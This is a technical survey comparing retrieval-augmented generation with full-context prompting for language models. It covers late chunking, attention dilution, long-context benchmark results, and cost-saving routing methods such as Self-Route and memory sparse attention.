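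Contextual embeddings can preserve some of a segment's context without adding text to it. In ordinary RAG, the embedding model processes each segment alone. With late chunking, the usual form of contextual embedding, it processes the whole document first and produces a vector for each token that reflects the text around it. The system then averages the token vectors within each segment. The vector for "He was born in Knoxville" can therefore carry some information about Tarantino, even though the segment doesn't name him. The document has to fit in the embedding model's context window, which was 8,192 tokens for three of the four models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

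*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) introduced ConTEB, a set of eight search tasks for segments that depend on the rest of their document, and InSeNT, which trains a late-chunking model to tell the right segment from others in the same document. *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on ConTEB. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right segment is nearer the top of the first ten results. In the football task, the test's makers removed players' names from most of the text.

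| Method | Average of the eight tasks | Football task | Ordinary passage search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 41.5 | 12.2 | 43.4 |
| Contriever, an older embedding model | 53.2 | 24.4 | 59.5 |
| Anthropic's added context | 72.4 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Late chunking with InSeNT training | 76.7 | 65.5 | 59.8 |
| Late chunking with Wang, Jiang and colleagues' training | 78.6 | 71.5 | 60.6 |

The rows use different embedding models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of context. Still, the football task shows how badly a search can do when the text no longer names its subject, and both kinds of added context recover much of the loss.

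These repairs restore only information from the segment's own document. In the toy example, a contextual embedding could bring the second fact's score for "Where was Quentin Tarantino born?" back to about 1.00. Its score for the original question about the director of Pulp Fiction would still be only 0.36, because the link between the film and Tarantino is in a different article.

Sharing context also makes the segments of one document more alike. For one of the football questions, about how many goals Gonçalo Ramos scored in the 2019–20 UEFA Youth League, the InSeNT model ranked the right segment 80th and one about his 2022–23 season 16th. It failed to rank the right segment first for 6,976 of 19,974 test questions, and in 82% of those cases another segment from the same document scored higher. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model harder on the closest wrong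 segment within each document, which moved the right segment for the Ramos question to first place.

Late chunking without such training can make retrieval much worse when the search is within one long document. Zhou and colleagues found that it improved searches over collections of documents by an average of 3% to 6%, depending on the embedding model. The gain nearly disappeared with paragraph segments, probably because many of the documents were only a paragraph long. When they searched for passages within single books, late chunking lowered the scores of all four models, by an average of 4% for the least affected and 53% for the worst.

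## How models fail when they are given everything

Full-context prompting avoids the losses of searching and cutting up documents, but the model must then find the needed facts itself. If an answer depends on two 25-token sentences in a million-token prompt, the other 99.995% of the prompt is distractor text.

### How attention finds a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and update that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens. The layer computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, which represents what information would be useful at that point in the text; a key, which represents what information the token can provide; and a value, which is the information it passes on.

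To update the last token of a question, the layer scores every token in the prompt by the dot product of the question token's query and that token's key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{s_u}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token *t*, and the sum runs over all tokens. The layer's output is the average of the values, weighted by α.

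This is like the similarity search in RAG, except that earlier layers have already mixed the surrounding text into each token's vector, as in late chunking.

Because the weights add up to 1, every distractor takes some weight away from the needed fact. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 and *n* other tokens all score 0. The relevant token's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+n}$$

and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

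| Other tokens | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

This effect is called attention dilution. To keep half of the attention weight, the relevant token's score has to equal the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, which is 9.2 for 10,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million.

Under the same formula, distractors that resemble the evidence are especially harmful. Adding ten such tokens, each scoring 9, to the 10,000-token case lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.69 to 0.19, because together they take as much weight as 81,000 unrelated tokens.

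Real models do better than this example. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute their own queries and keys, so a fact that scores low in one head may score high in another. Training can also push the scores of useless tokens well below zero. Even a small weight on the right fact may be enough, because the values of unrelated tokens partly cancel when the layer averages them. A little information about the right passage in one layer can then raise that passage's score in the next.

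### Measuring the dilution

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured attention dilution inside a small model with 600 million parameters. They trained it to read a set of documents and a question, then write the code number of the document that answers the question. The model received 256 documents at a time in training and up to 10,000, or about a million tokens, in the tests.

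The table compares two measures. The first is the share of one layer's attention output that came from the right document, calculated for 100 questions from MS MARCO. The layer is the one where the model settles on the first digit of its answer. The second is recall@1, the percentage of 400 questions for which a system put the right document first. The embedding search used a model of the same size, trained on the same data.

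| Documents | Share of attention output from the right document | Recall@1, trained model | Recall@1, embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so later layers still received a strong signal, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents. Some heads kept finding the right document for longer than the model did. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked it first for 33% of questions, but the model named it for only 18.8%.

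Two changes to the model supported this diagnosis. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents raised recall@1 at 10,000 documents from 0.2 to about 17. Letting only the 256 best-scoring documents into the later layers raised it to 18.8. This second change is much like the retrieval step in RAG, except that the model's own attention selects the documents.

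Gollapudi and colleagues also gave the task to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, without any training for it. Its recall@1 fell from 95.0 with 500 documents to 16.2 with 10,000, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to a 600-million-parameter model trained on short inputs. They couldn't examine Gemini's attention, so dilution is a plausible but unproven cause of its decline.

The test was also unusually hard. For each question, the 10,000 documents included 24 near-misses that an embedding model had picked for their similarity to the question. The smallest version had few of these, because most of its 500 documents were the right answers to other questions. Adding documents therefore made the distractors more similar to the question as well as more numerous. Embedding search's performance fell almost as much as Gemini's, so the result doesn't favor RAG. Each question also needed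 only one fact, so the test didn't require linking several.

### Why a second fact is harder

In the Pulp Fiction question, the model can't look for Tarantino's birthplace until it has worked out that he is the director. If it answers immediately, both steps have to happen in one pass through the layers. Some layer has to bring in his name from the passage about the film, and only later layers can form a query that matches a passage about his birth.

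That may leave little room for a second lookup. In the small model that Gollapudi and colleagues studied, information about which document was relevant built up between layers 11 and 20 of 28. If every lookup took that many layers, a second wouldn't fit after the first. Larger models have more layers and may do parts of this work in parallel.

Writing out the reasoning removes the limit, because the model runs all its layers again for each token it writes. Once it has written "The director is Quentin Tarantino", attention can use the name, and all the layers are available for the second lookup. The equivalent step in retrieval is adding the missing name to the search query.

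Banerjee and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning with their modified NoLiMa texts, which lacked the sentence that explains brandade. The model had to know for itself that a vegan can't eat it. They compared a prompt that asked for an answer and the supporting line numbers with one that asked for up to three sentences of reasoning and then an answer. Averaged over ten models, reasoning raised accuracy by 8.5 points on questions about fish and by 27.2 points on those about brandade. On the brandade questions, GPT-5 gained 5.9 points and GPT-OSS-120B gained 68.8.

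Some of that gain came from dropping the line numbers. When both prompts asked for them, reasoning added 2.2 points on the fish questions and 12.3 on the brandade questions, so it still helped much more on the questions with an extra link.

Asking for line numbers can itself work like a short reasoning step, perhaps because the requested format puts them before the answer. At 500,000 characters, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the brandade type of question from 69% to 100%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 88% to 63%.

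### Where the evidence sits

Early research on long prompts focused on where the relevant text appeared. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues gave 2023 models a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. Because of this finding, it became standard advice for RAG systems to put the best segments at the beginning and end of the prompt.

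The effect has mostly faded in this kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight recent models and 20 documents per question, and put the right document in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. The gaps were somewhat wider in other languages, and DeepSeek V4's reached 6.2 points in Arabic. Position made almost no difference for models that write out long reasoning before answering.

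Twenty documents make a fairly short prompt, though, and the question always came at the end. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine recent models on school math problems placed at different points in about 8,000 tokens of other text. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4%, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi K2.5 40%. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 percentage points of their accuracy when it appeared only there.

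The second copy was less reliable at 64,000 tokens, where two of the four models with clear losses in the middle recovered fully and the other two stayed 10 to 12 points short. Each test had only 50 problems, but losses as large as the Qwen model's can't be chance. The results support Google's advice to put the question last.

A theoretical paper, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), argues that deep transformers have this weakness before any training. In its mathematical model, the beginning and end of a text influence the output more than the middle does, and in an experiment the imbalance grew during the first 100 training steps. The paper also suggests that specially designed training might overcome the bias. Ordinary training already seems to overcome much of it when the question comes last, since the gaps for GPT-5.2 and other large models are small.

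### Evidence that shares no words with the question

Early tests of long prompts often asked models to find a sentence that repeated words from the question, so a model could find it by matching words, much as keyword search does. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removed that shortcut, and most of the dozen models tested lost more than half of their short-text accuracy when the prompt reached 32,000 tokens.

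Banerjee and colleagues' version tests newer models on similar questions. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly when they had to supply a link from their own knowledge, as with brandade, and wrote only the answer.

| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 75 |
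| Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 81 | 69 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 | 81 | 38 | too long |

Each cell covers only 16 cases, so a single case shifts the score by about 6 points and small differences aren't meaningful. GPT-5's accuracy hardly fell, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more than half of theirs. Gemini 3 Flash was uneven at every length, so length probably wasn't its main difficulty. On the easier questions, such as who can't eat fish, all five models scored 100% at 10,000 characters and at least 75% at 500,000.

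A million characters is about 250,000 tokens, so these tests fill about a quarter of the context windows of today's strongest models.

### Length without distraction

A model might find the evidence in a long prompt and still answer badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They took short tasks that models could already do, such as math problems, exam questions and coding exercises, and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between.

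In one test, models had to repeat the evidence and the question word for word to show whether they could find the evidence. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did so perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, about as often as with short prompts, but its accuracy on the same questions fell by 24.2%. For both small open models in this test, much of the loss came within the first 7,000 tokens.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. In one example, the prompt contained the value of *x1* and the statement that *x2* equals *x1*, followed by 25,000 blank spaces and a question about the value of *x3*, defined as *x2* plus 46. The model correctly repeated all three statements but then answered that *x2* was unknown and *x3* couldn't be found.

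A stricter version of the experiment blocked attention to the filler, so the model could use only the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount. Dilution can't explain that loss, since the blocked tokens receive no attention weight. The only remaining difference from the short prompt is the distance between the evidence and the question. Models may handle that distance badly because their training texts rarely link passages so far apart.

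The results for commercial models were uneven. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the math problems and 1 point on the exam questions, while a Gemini model gained 6.2 points on the math problems. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the exam questions, falling to about 15%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers, perhaps because the input was so strange.

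One remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only that copy. In one study, this improved GPT-4o's results on a set of long-prompt tests by up to 4%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may do something similar without being asked when they restate the facts before working on them.

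### Losses up to a million tokens

The broadest recent measurements come from *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models on eight abilities, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. For each ability tested over that full range, it reports two averages, one over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and one over lengths up to 1 million. Both give longer prompts more weight.

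Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best overall result up to 128,000 tokens. On the retrieval test, which hides eight easily confused items in a long text, it scored 84.96 up to 128,000 tokens and 49.67 up to 1 million. The second score includes the first range, so the average between 128,000 and 1 million tokens is about 45.

| Model and ability | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
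| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, retrieval | 84.96 | 49.67 |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 88.21 | 47.31 |
| GPT-5.2, finding the passages that answer a question | 74.87 | 30.51 |

The losses depended heavily on the task. Both models still scored about 98 at up to 1 million tokens when they had to learn from a long list of labeled examples how to label new ones. In that task, many examples can each contribute a little to the answer. Retrieval depends on a few particular tokens, so dilution should hurt it more.

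The overall score fell by 24.3% on average between the two ranges, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Of the 15 models that wrote out their reasoning, 11 lost less than 25%. The models that did not lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. Huang, Wang and colleagues call this a correlation, because reasoning models also differ from the others in their training. Some of the losses also occurred because the researchers cut out the middle of any prompt longer than a model's context window, so the model never received that text.

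Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, found similar losses at shorter lengths, in tests closer to ordinary office work. Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, generated business-style documents from a database, so every question had a known answer. Of the 35 open-weight models tested, 26 could take prompts of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Their median loss between the two lengths was 10.4 points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3.

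Eleven models also took prompts of 200,000 tokens, and scored an average of 23.9 points lower than they did at 32,000. Some declined gradually, while others collapsed. Qwen3 Next 80B fell from 93.9% at 32,000 tokens to 87.9% at 128,000 and 82.7% at 200,000. GLM 4.6 fell from 93.3% to 85.8% and then to 37.7%, so its score at 128,000 tokens was a poor guide to its score at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, it also invented answers to 72% of the questions about things the documents didn't contain.

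Accuracy fell fastest on questions that draw on several documents. When the prompt grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document, and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that required counting, comparing or linking facts across documents. But the longer prompts contained more documents, so a counting question may also have had more items to count. The gap therefore can't be attributed to attention alone.

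None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon. The newest models in ATLAS are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Roig tested older models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, a fairly small decline, so applying the average losses to the latest models would be a mistake.

### A test that stays easy at any length

Some models can link two facts in a long text almost without error. Banerjee and colleagues built a test that used 66,834 invented one-sentence facts as distractors. They inserted a pair of facts at random positions in each text, such as "Himalaya Inc. launched a new smart wearable called FitBand" and "Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai," then asked which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% or higher at every length up to a million characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% to 100% up to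 700,000 characters.

These results show that length alone doesn't make a modern model fail, at least up to about a quarter of a million tokens. They don't show that linking facts is generally easy, because the test avoids two of the main difficulties. The researchers made sure that no distractor could pass for one of the inserted facts. The question also shares words with both facts ("smart wearable", "launched", "based in Mumbai"), so a model can find each one without first learning the company's name. In the attention example, these conditions correspond to a high score for the relevant tokens and low scores for everything else, which is the case where a large *n* does the least harm.

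The Gemini 3 Flash results fit that explanation. The model was nearly perfect here, but it put the right document first for only 16.2% of questions when the prompt held thousands of close lookalikes. That prompt was about four times as long, so length may account for some of the difference.

### Using both facts

A correct answer doesn't show that the model used every fact it needed. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with the two-fact version of their NoLiMa texts, which does include the sentence about brandade. They asked the model for both the answer and the line numbers of all the evidence.

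| Model | Cited the fact about the character | Cited the fact about the food or drink |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually left out the fact about the food, though they may have found it. Many models learned in training that brandade contains fish, so they can answer without the sentence and may omit it for that reason. This can't explain the o3-mini result, because the text is the only source for which character is vegan.

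So that prior knowledge couldn't help the models, the researchers replaced the true facts with false ones, such as a sentence saying that black coffee is made with whole milk. A model that follows the text should conclude that a lactose-intolerant character can't drink black coffee. Across the models, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and the share of answers that were correct and cited both facts fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell for every model except Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points.

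Models cited the false food facts 4.6 points less often than the true ones, which suggests they weren't skipping food facts only because they already knew them. Many correct answers still lacked full citations, possibly because the text mentions only one character with a restricted diet, which makes that character easy to guess.

Citations were also incomplete on real news articles. When the prompt was guaranteed to contain every needed MultiHop-RAG article, GPT-5 answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every needed line on only 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 82% and 8%. The citation standard is strict, since a model gets no credit for citing another article that reports the same fact. Even so, someone who checks an answer by following its citations would often find some of the evidence missing.

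### A design meant to stop the decline

If dilution comes from having too many tokens in the softmax, one remedy is to keep that number fixed as the collection grows. In March 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *MSA*, introduced memory sparse attention, which builds a selection step into the model itself. They added it to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained the selection and the answering together. It works as follows:

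1. The model processes each document separately, before any question arrives, and numbers the positions in each one from zero. A document therefore looks the same to the model whether the collection holds ten documents or a million.
2. It averages the keys and values over blocks of 64 tokens, which makes them much smaller to store. It also computes a third set of vectors, called routing keys, that serve only for selection.
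3. When a question arrives, each layer in the second half of the model compares the question with all the routing keys by cosine similarity. It keeps the 16 documents with the best-matching blocks.
4. Attention then covers only the question and those 16 documents.

With documents of about 1,000 tokens, step 4 leaves roughly 250 blocks in the softmax, however large the collection is. In the idealized example, a relevant token that scores 10 against 250 others keeps 99% of the weight. But a document left out at step 3 can't contribute to the answer, just as in RAG.

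For questions that need several facts, the model repeats the process. It writes the code numbers of the documents it has selected, and the system adds their full text to the question. The model then selects again using that text, and it writes the answer once it has enough. The second selection can therefore use the name "Tarantino", which is not in the original question. Without this repetition, the model's score on HotpotQA fell from 4.02 to 3.25 on a scale of 0 to 5, but its scores on three sets of mostly single-fact questions hardly changed.

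Chen and colleagues tested the design on MS MARCO questions with collections of 16,000 to 100 million tokens. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 5. The average score fell 8.8%, from 4.023 to 3.669, between the smallest and largest collections. The original Qwen3 model, which uses ordinary attention, dropped below 1.5 by 512,000 tokens. The 100-million-token version ran on two graphics processors because only the routing keys had to be in their memory, and the rest could stay in the computer's main memory.

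The gains were smaller where the facts were hardest to link. On MuSiQue, the model scored 2.211, and the best RAG system built on the same Qwen3 model scored 2.095. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the design still struggles when evidence is spread over closely connected documents.

Gollapudi and colleagues tested the published model on their own MS MARCO collections, with the near-misses included. Its recall@1 fell from 93.8 with 500 documents to 16.0 with 10,000, slightly below ordinary embedding search at 20.2. Both results can be right, because Chen and colleagues graded the final answer, which a model can often get from any of several passages, while Gollapudi and colleagues required the model to name one particular document among many similar ones. On HotpotQA, where embedding search also held up better, the same model's recall@1 fell only from 97.0 to 75.5.

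## Direct comparisons of accuracy and cost

Both approaches lose accuracy as a collection grows, so comparing them requires running both on the same questions with the same model. Researchers have done this since 2023 and reached opposite conclusions. Full-context prompting has usually done better on questions that need several facts, if the model is strong and the documents fit in its context window. RAG has done better with weaker models and in several tests on long conversations, and it usually costs much less.

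### An early lead for full context

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on nine test sets, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had context windows of 1 million, 128,000 and 16,000 tokens. Seven of the sets came from LongBench, a collection of tasks on long texts, including HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The average text length in these seven sets ranged from 3,600 to 18,400 words. The other two sets contained questions about whole novels of roughly 145,000 words.

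For RAG, the researchers cut the same texts into 300-word segments and gave the model the five closest to the question. The comparison was therefore pool-matched, although the full-context prompts were much longer. Most of the scores are F1, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. These are the averages for each group of test sets:

| Test sets | Gemini 1.5 Pro, full | Gemini 1.5 Pro, RAG | GPT-4o, full | GPT-4o, RAG | GPT-3.5 Turbo, full | GPT-3.5 Turbo, RAG |
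|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three multi-hop sets | 55.0 | 43.1 | 58.3 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 29.8 |
| Four other LongBench sets | 38.4 | 34.1 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 33.8 | 31.1 |
| Two sets on novels | 64.3 | 35.3 | 54.4 | 27.7 | 24.6 | 29.5 |

Across all nine datasets, full context beat retrieval by 12.4 points with Gemini, 16.1 with GPT-4o and 1.7 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper's text gives leads of 7.6, 13.1 and 3.6 points respectively, which match the seven LongBench datasets alone. Within LongBench, the lead for the two stronger models was about three to five times as large on the multi-hop datasets as on the others.

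RAG did better only on the novels with GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model's context window held less than a tenth of a novel, so full-context prompting left out most of the text, while retrieval could select segments from anywhere in the book.

To find out why RAG failed, Li, Li and colleagues read through questions that the model had declined to answer from the retrieved segments. They found four common reasons:

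- The question needs several steps, and the search for a later fact depends on the result of an earlier one. Their example asks for the nationality of a song's performer.
- The question is too general to match any particular passage, such as what a group thinks about something.
- The question is long and complicated, so one embedding represents it poorly.
- The answer is implicit and requires an understanding of the whole text, such as what caused a shadow that a story never explains directly.

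They then had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort all the declined LongBench questions into these groups. Multi-step questions were the most common on the three multi-hop sets. The researchers hand-checked the questions Gemini put under "other" and found that most were also multi-step.

### Trying retrieval first

The two approaches gave identical answers to 63% of the questions, including many wrong ones. For those questions the longer prompt bought nothing, so Li, Li and colleagues proposed a method called Self-Route:

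1. Search as usual, and give the model the top segments. Tell it to answer or to write "unanswerable".
2. If the model answers, keep the answer.
3. If it writes "unanswerable", send the full text and keep the answer to that.

The table shows averages over all nine test sets. The last column compares the tokens that Self-Route used with those that full-context prompting used.

| Model | Full context | RAG | Self-Route | Answered from segments | Tokens used |
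|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 | 46.4 | 77% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 57% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.1 | 30.3 | 35.3 | 74% | 39% |

Self-Route saves least on multi-hop questions. If the model answers a share *a* of the questions from *k* segments of *s* tokens each, and the full text has *N* tokens, the average prompt is about

$$ks + (1-a)N$$

tokens long. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o answered only 30% of the questions from the segments. The five segments held 1,500 words and the average text 11,196, so the formula predicts 83% of the full-context cost. The measured figure was 85%.

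The method also depends on the model noticing when evidence is missing. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o answered 52.5% of the questions from the segments, and its final score of 62.1 nearly matched the 62.4 it got with full context. Gemini answered 84.5% from the segments and scored 55.2, compared with 61.9 with full context. It probably answered many questions with incomplete evidence, as the models in Joren and colleagues' study did.

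*Route Before Retrieve* (2026) describes Self-Route as "failure-driven" because the model sees the full text only after the retrieved text has proved inadequate. Choosing between retrieval and the full text before searching would avoid the cost of a first attempt that is likely to fail.

### LaRA

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaRA*, built a test set for this comparison with 2,326 questions about novels, company financial statements and academic papers. The texts nearly fill context windows of either 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers chose statements and papers from 2024 and replaced the characters' names in the novels. GPT-4o generated the questions from human-written examples and graded the answers. Its grades agreed closely with human grades on the samples the researchers checked.

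The questions cover four tasks:

- Location: find a fact stated in one place.
- Reasoning: infer or calculate something from the text.
- Comparison: combine two separate parts of the text.
- Hallucination detection: recognize that the text doesn't contain the answer.

For RAG, a search combining embeddings with BM25 selected five 600-token segments. The table shows full context's average lead over RAG across eleven models, in points. Negative numbers mean that RAG did better.

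| Task | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.08 | −5.25 |
| Reasoning | 4.66 | −1.39 |
| Comparison | 15.22 | 14.30 |
| Hallucination detection | −10.38 | −22.36 |
| Overall | 2.40 | −3.68 |

Of LaRA's tasks, comparison is most like a multi-hop question, and full context did better on it with ten of the eleven models at both lengths. A search easily handles comparison questions that name both things, as Kumar's results showed, but many of LaRA's comparison questions don't name both. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that some describe one side in detail and the other only briefly, and that others are too abstract to match a specific passage.

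At 128,000 tokens, RAG overtook full context in the overall score, but full context still led by about 2.6 points on average on the three tasks other than hallucination detection, which accounts for a quarter of that score. One model, Mistral Nemo 12B, also had a large effect, scoring 15.2% with the full text and 53.3% with RAG. Without it, the two methods were nearly tied on average across the other ten models.

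The lead depended mostly on how strong the model was. At 128,000 tokens, the overall scores included:

| Model | Full context | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.7% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9% | 49.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 15.2% | 53.3% |

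RAG scores varied much less than full-context scores because five segments are short enough for any of these models to read. The paper says commercial models consistently did better with full context, but GPT-4o mini did slightly better with RAG at this length.

RAG's advantage on hallucination detection may come partly from failed searches, which also led models to respond "Unanswerable" in the QASPER-MP test.

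### Questions that models can't answer from memory

Questions that a model can answer from memory make the two approaches look more alike, because the model will get them right with either one. To remove such questions, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, had GPT-4o answer 19,188 questions from 12 test sets without any documents. They then tested only on the 13,628 it got wrong.

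The filter removed the questions that GPT-4o answered from memory, which made up 55% of 2WikiMultiHopQA, 49% of HotpotQA and about a quarter of MuSiQue. It isn't perfect, because a model may know one link of a chain without knowing the answer.

The researchers gave RAG a strong search method, RAPTOR. Full context still answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.0% for RAG. Their results for the multi-hop sets, and for two others where RAG did relatively well, were:

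| Test set | Questions | Full context | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1,036 | 57% | 42% |
| HotpotQA | 1,113 | 79% | 65% |
| MuSiQue | 1,663 | 49% | 40% |
| QASPER (research papers) | 2,674 | 33% | 32% |
| MultiDoc2Dial (dialogues) | 158 | 9% | 24% |

RAG correctly answered 1,294 questions that full context missed, almost a tenth of the total, and full context correctly answered 2,287 that RAG missed. RAG's clearest win was on MultiDoc2Dial, where it got 38 questions right and full context got 14. Those figures count only exact matches with the reference. But when the researchers also gave credit for the closer of two inexact answers, full context did better on 65 questions and RAG on 58.

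In one example, RAG failed on a question about the debt-to-GDP ratio of the country whose government Anthony Ukpo had served in. The model correctly identified the country as Nigeria, but the search hadn't returned the passage with Nigeria's ratio, so the model answered that the context didn't contain it. This kind of response was rare with full context.

The model misread questions more often with full-context prompting than with retrieval. With full context, for example, it answered "In Gambling" when asked where a character named Valancourt lost his wealth. The correct answer was Paris.

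### Long conversations

The strongest recent results for RAG come from tests of chatbot memory, in which a model answers questions about its past conversations with a user. Two studies from October 2026 compared searching the raw messages with putting the full history in the prompt. Both focused mainly on memory systems that turn conversations into stored facts or summaries, and used the full history as one of the baselines.

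These comparisons use the same test set, LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions, each with its own long history of dated chat sessions. It includes 133 multi-session questions, whose evidence is spread over several conversations.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, compared plain RAG with full-history prompting, using the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the reader. The RAG system treated each message as a segment and retrieved 10 segments per question. With RAG, the model answered 78.0% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly, compared with 22.2% with the full history. On BEAM-100K, another set of questions about long conversations, the scores were 56.0% and 24.4%. The study gives no full-history score for multi-session questions, but in a separate test with 1,000 tokens of retrieved text, the best raw-message search scored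 74.4% on them.

Zhou and colleagues capped the full-history prompt at 100,000 tokens and dropped the oldest messages from longer histories, so some of the evidence may have been missing.

The reader also mattered a great deal. In Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, the reader on the same 500 questions was GPT-4.1 mini:

| Questions | Full history | Retrieval |
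|---|---|---|
| All | 65.6% | 87.5% |
| Multi-session | 51.1% | 77.7% |

Their search went slightly beyond plain RAG by adding a reranker, which chose 15 of the 128 closest 256-token segments for the reader model.

Bao and colleagues reused many baseline scores from earlier papers, and the full-history score may be one of them. If so, the reader model could have received different instructions for the full-history and retrieval scores. One sign of this is that the full history scored 16.7% and retrieval scored 100% on 30 questions about the user's preferences. Those questions account for 5 of the 22 points between the overall scores. The 27-point gap on multi-session questions is still large, but a modern frontier model might narrow it.

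In another test in the same paper, the choice of reader reversed the result. MEME has 100 simulated histories in which facts change over time, with 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation mixed in. Its hardest questions, called cascade questions, depend on a rule stated earlier. For example, a user might say that Ana will lead a project if it moves to Berlin, and mention weeks later that it has moved. Nothing in the question "Who leads the project?" points to the message about the move.

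The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two readers. In the last row for each, the prompt contained only the evidence, in chronological order.

| Reader | Prompt | All question types | Cascade questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Full history | 29.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Retrieval | 39.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Evidence only | 50.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Full history | 63.2 | 48.2 |
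| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Retrieval | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Evidence only | 85.5 | 82.3 |

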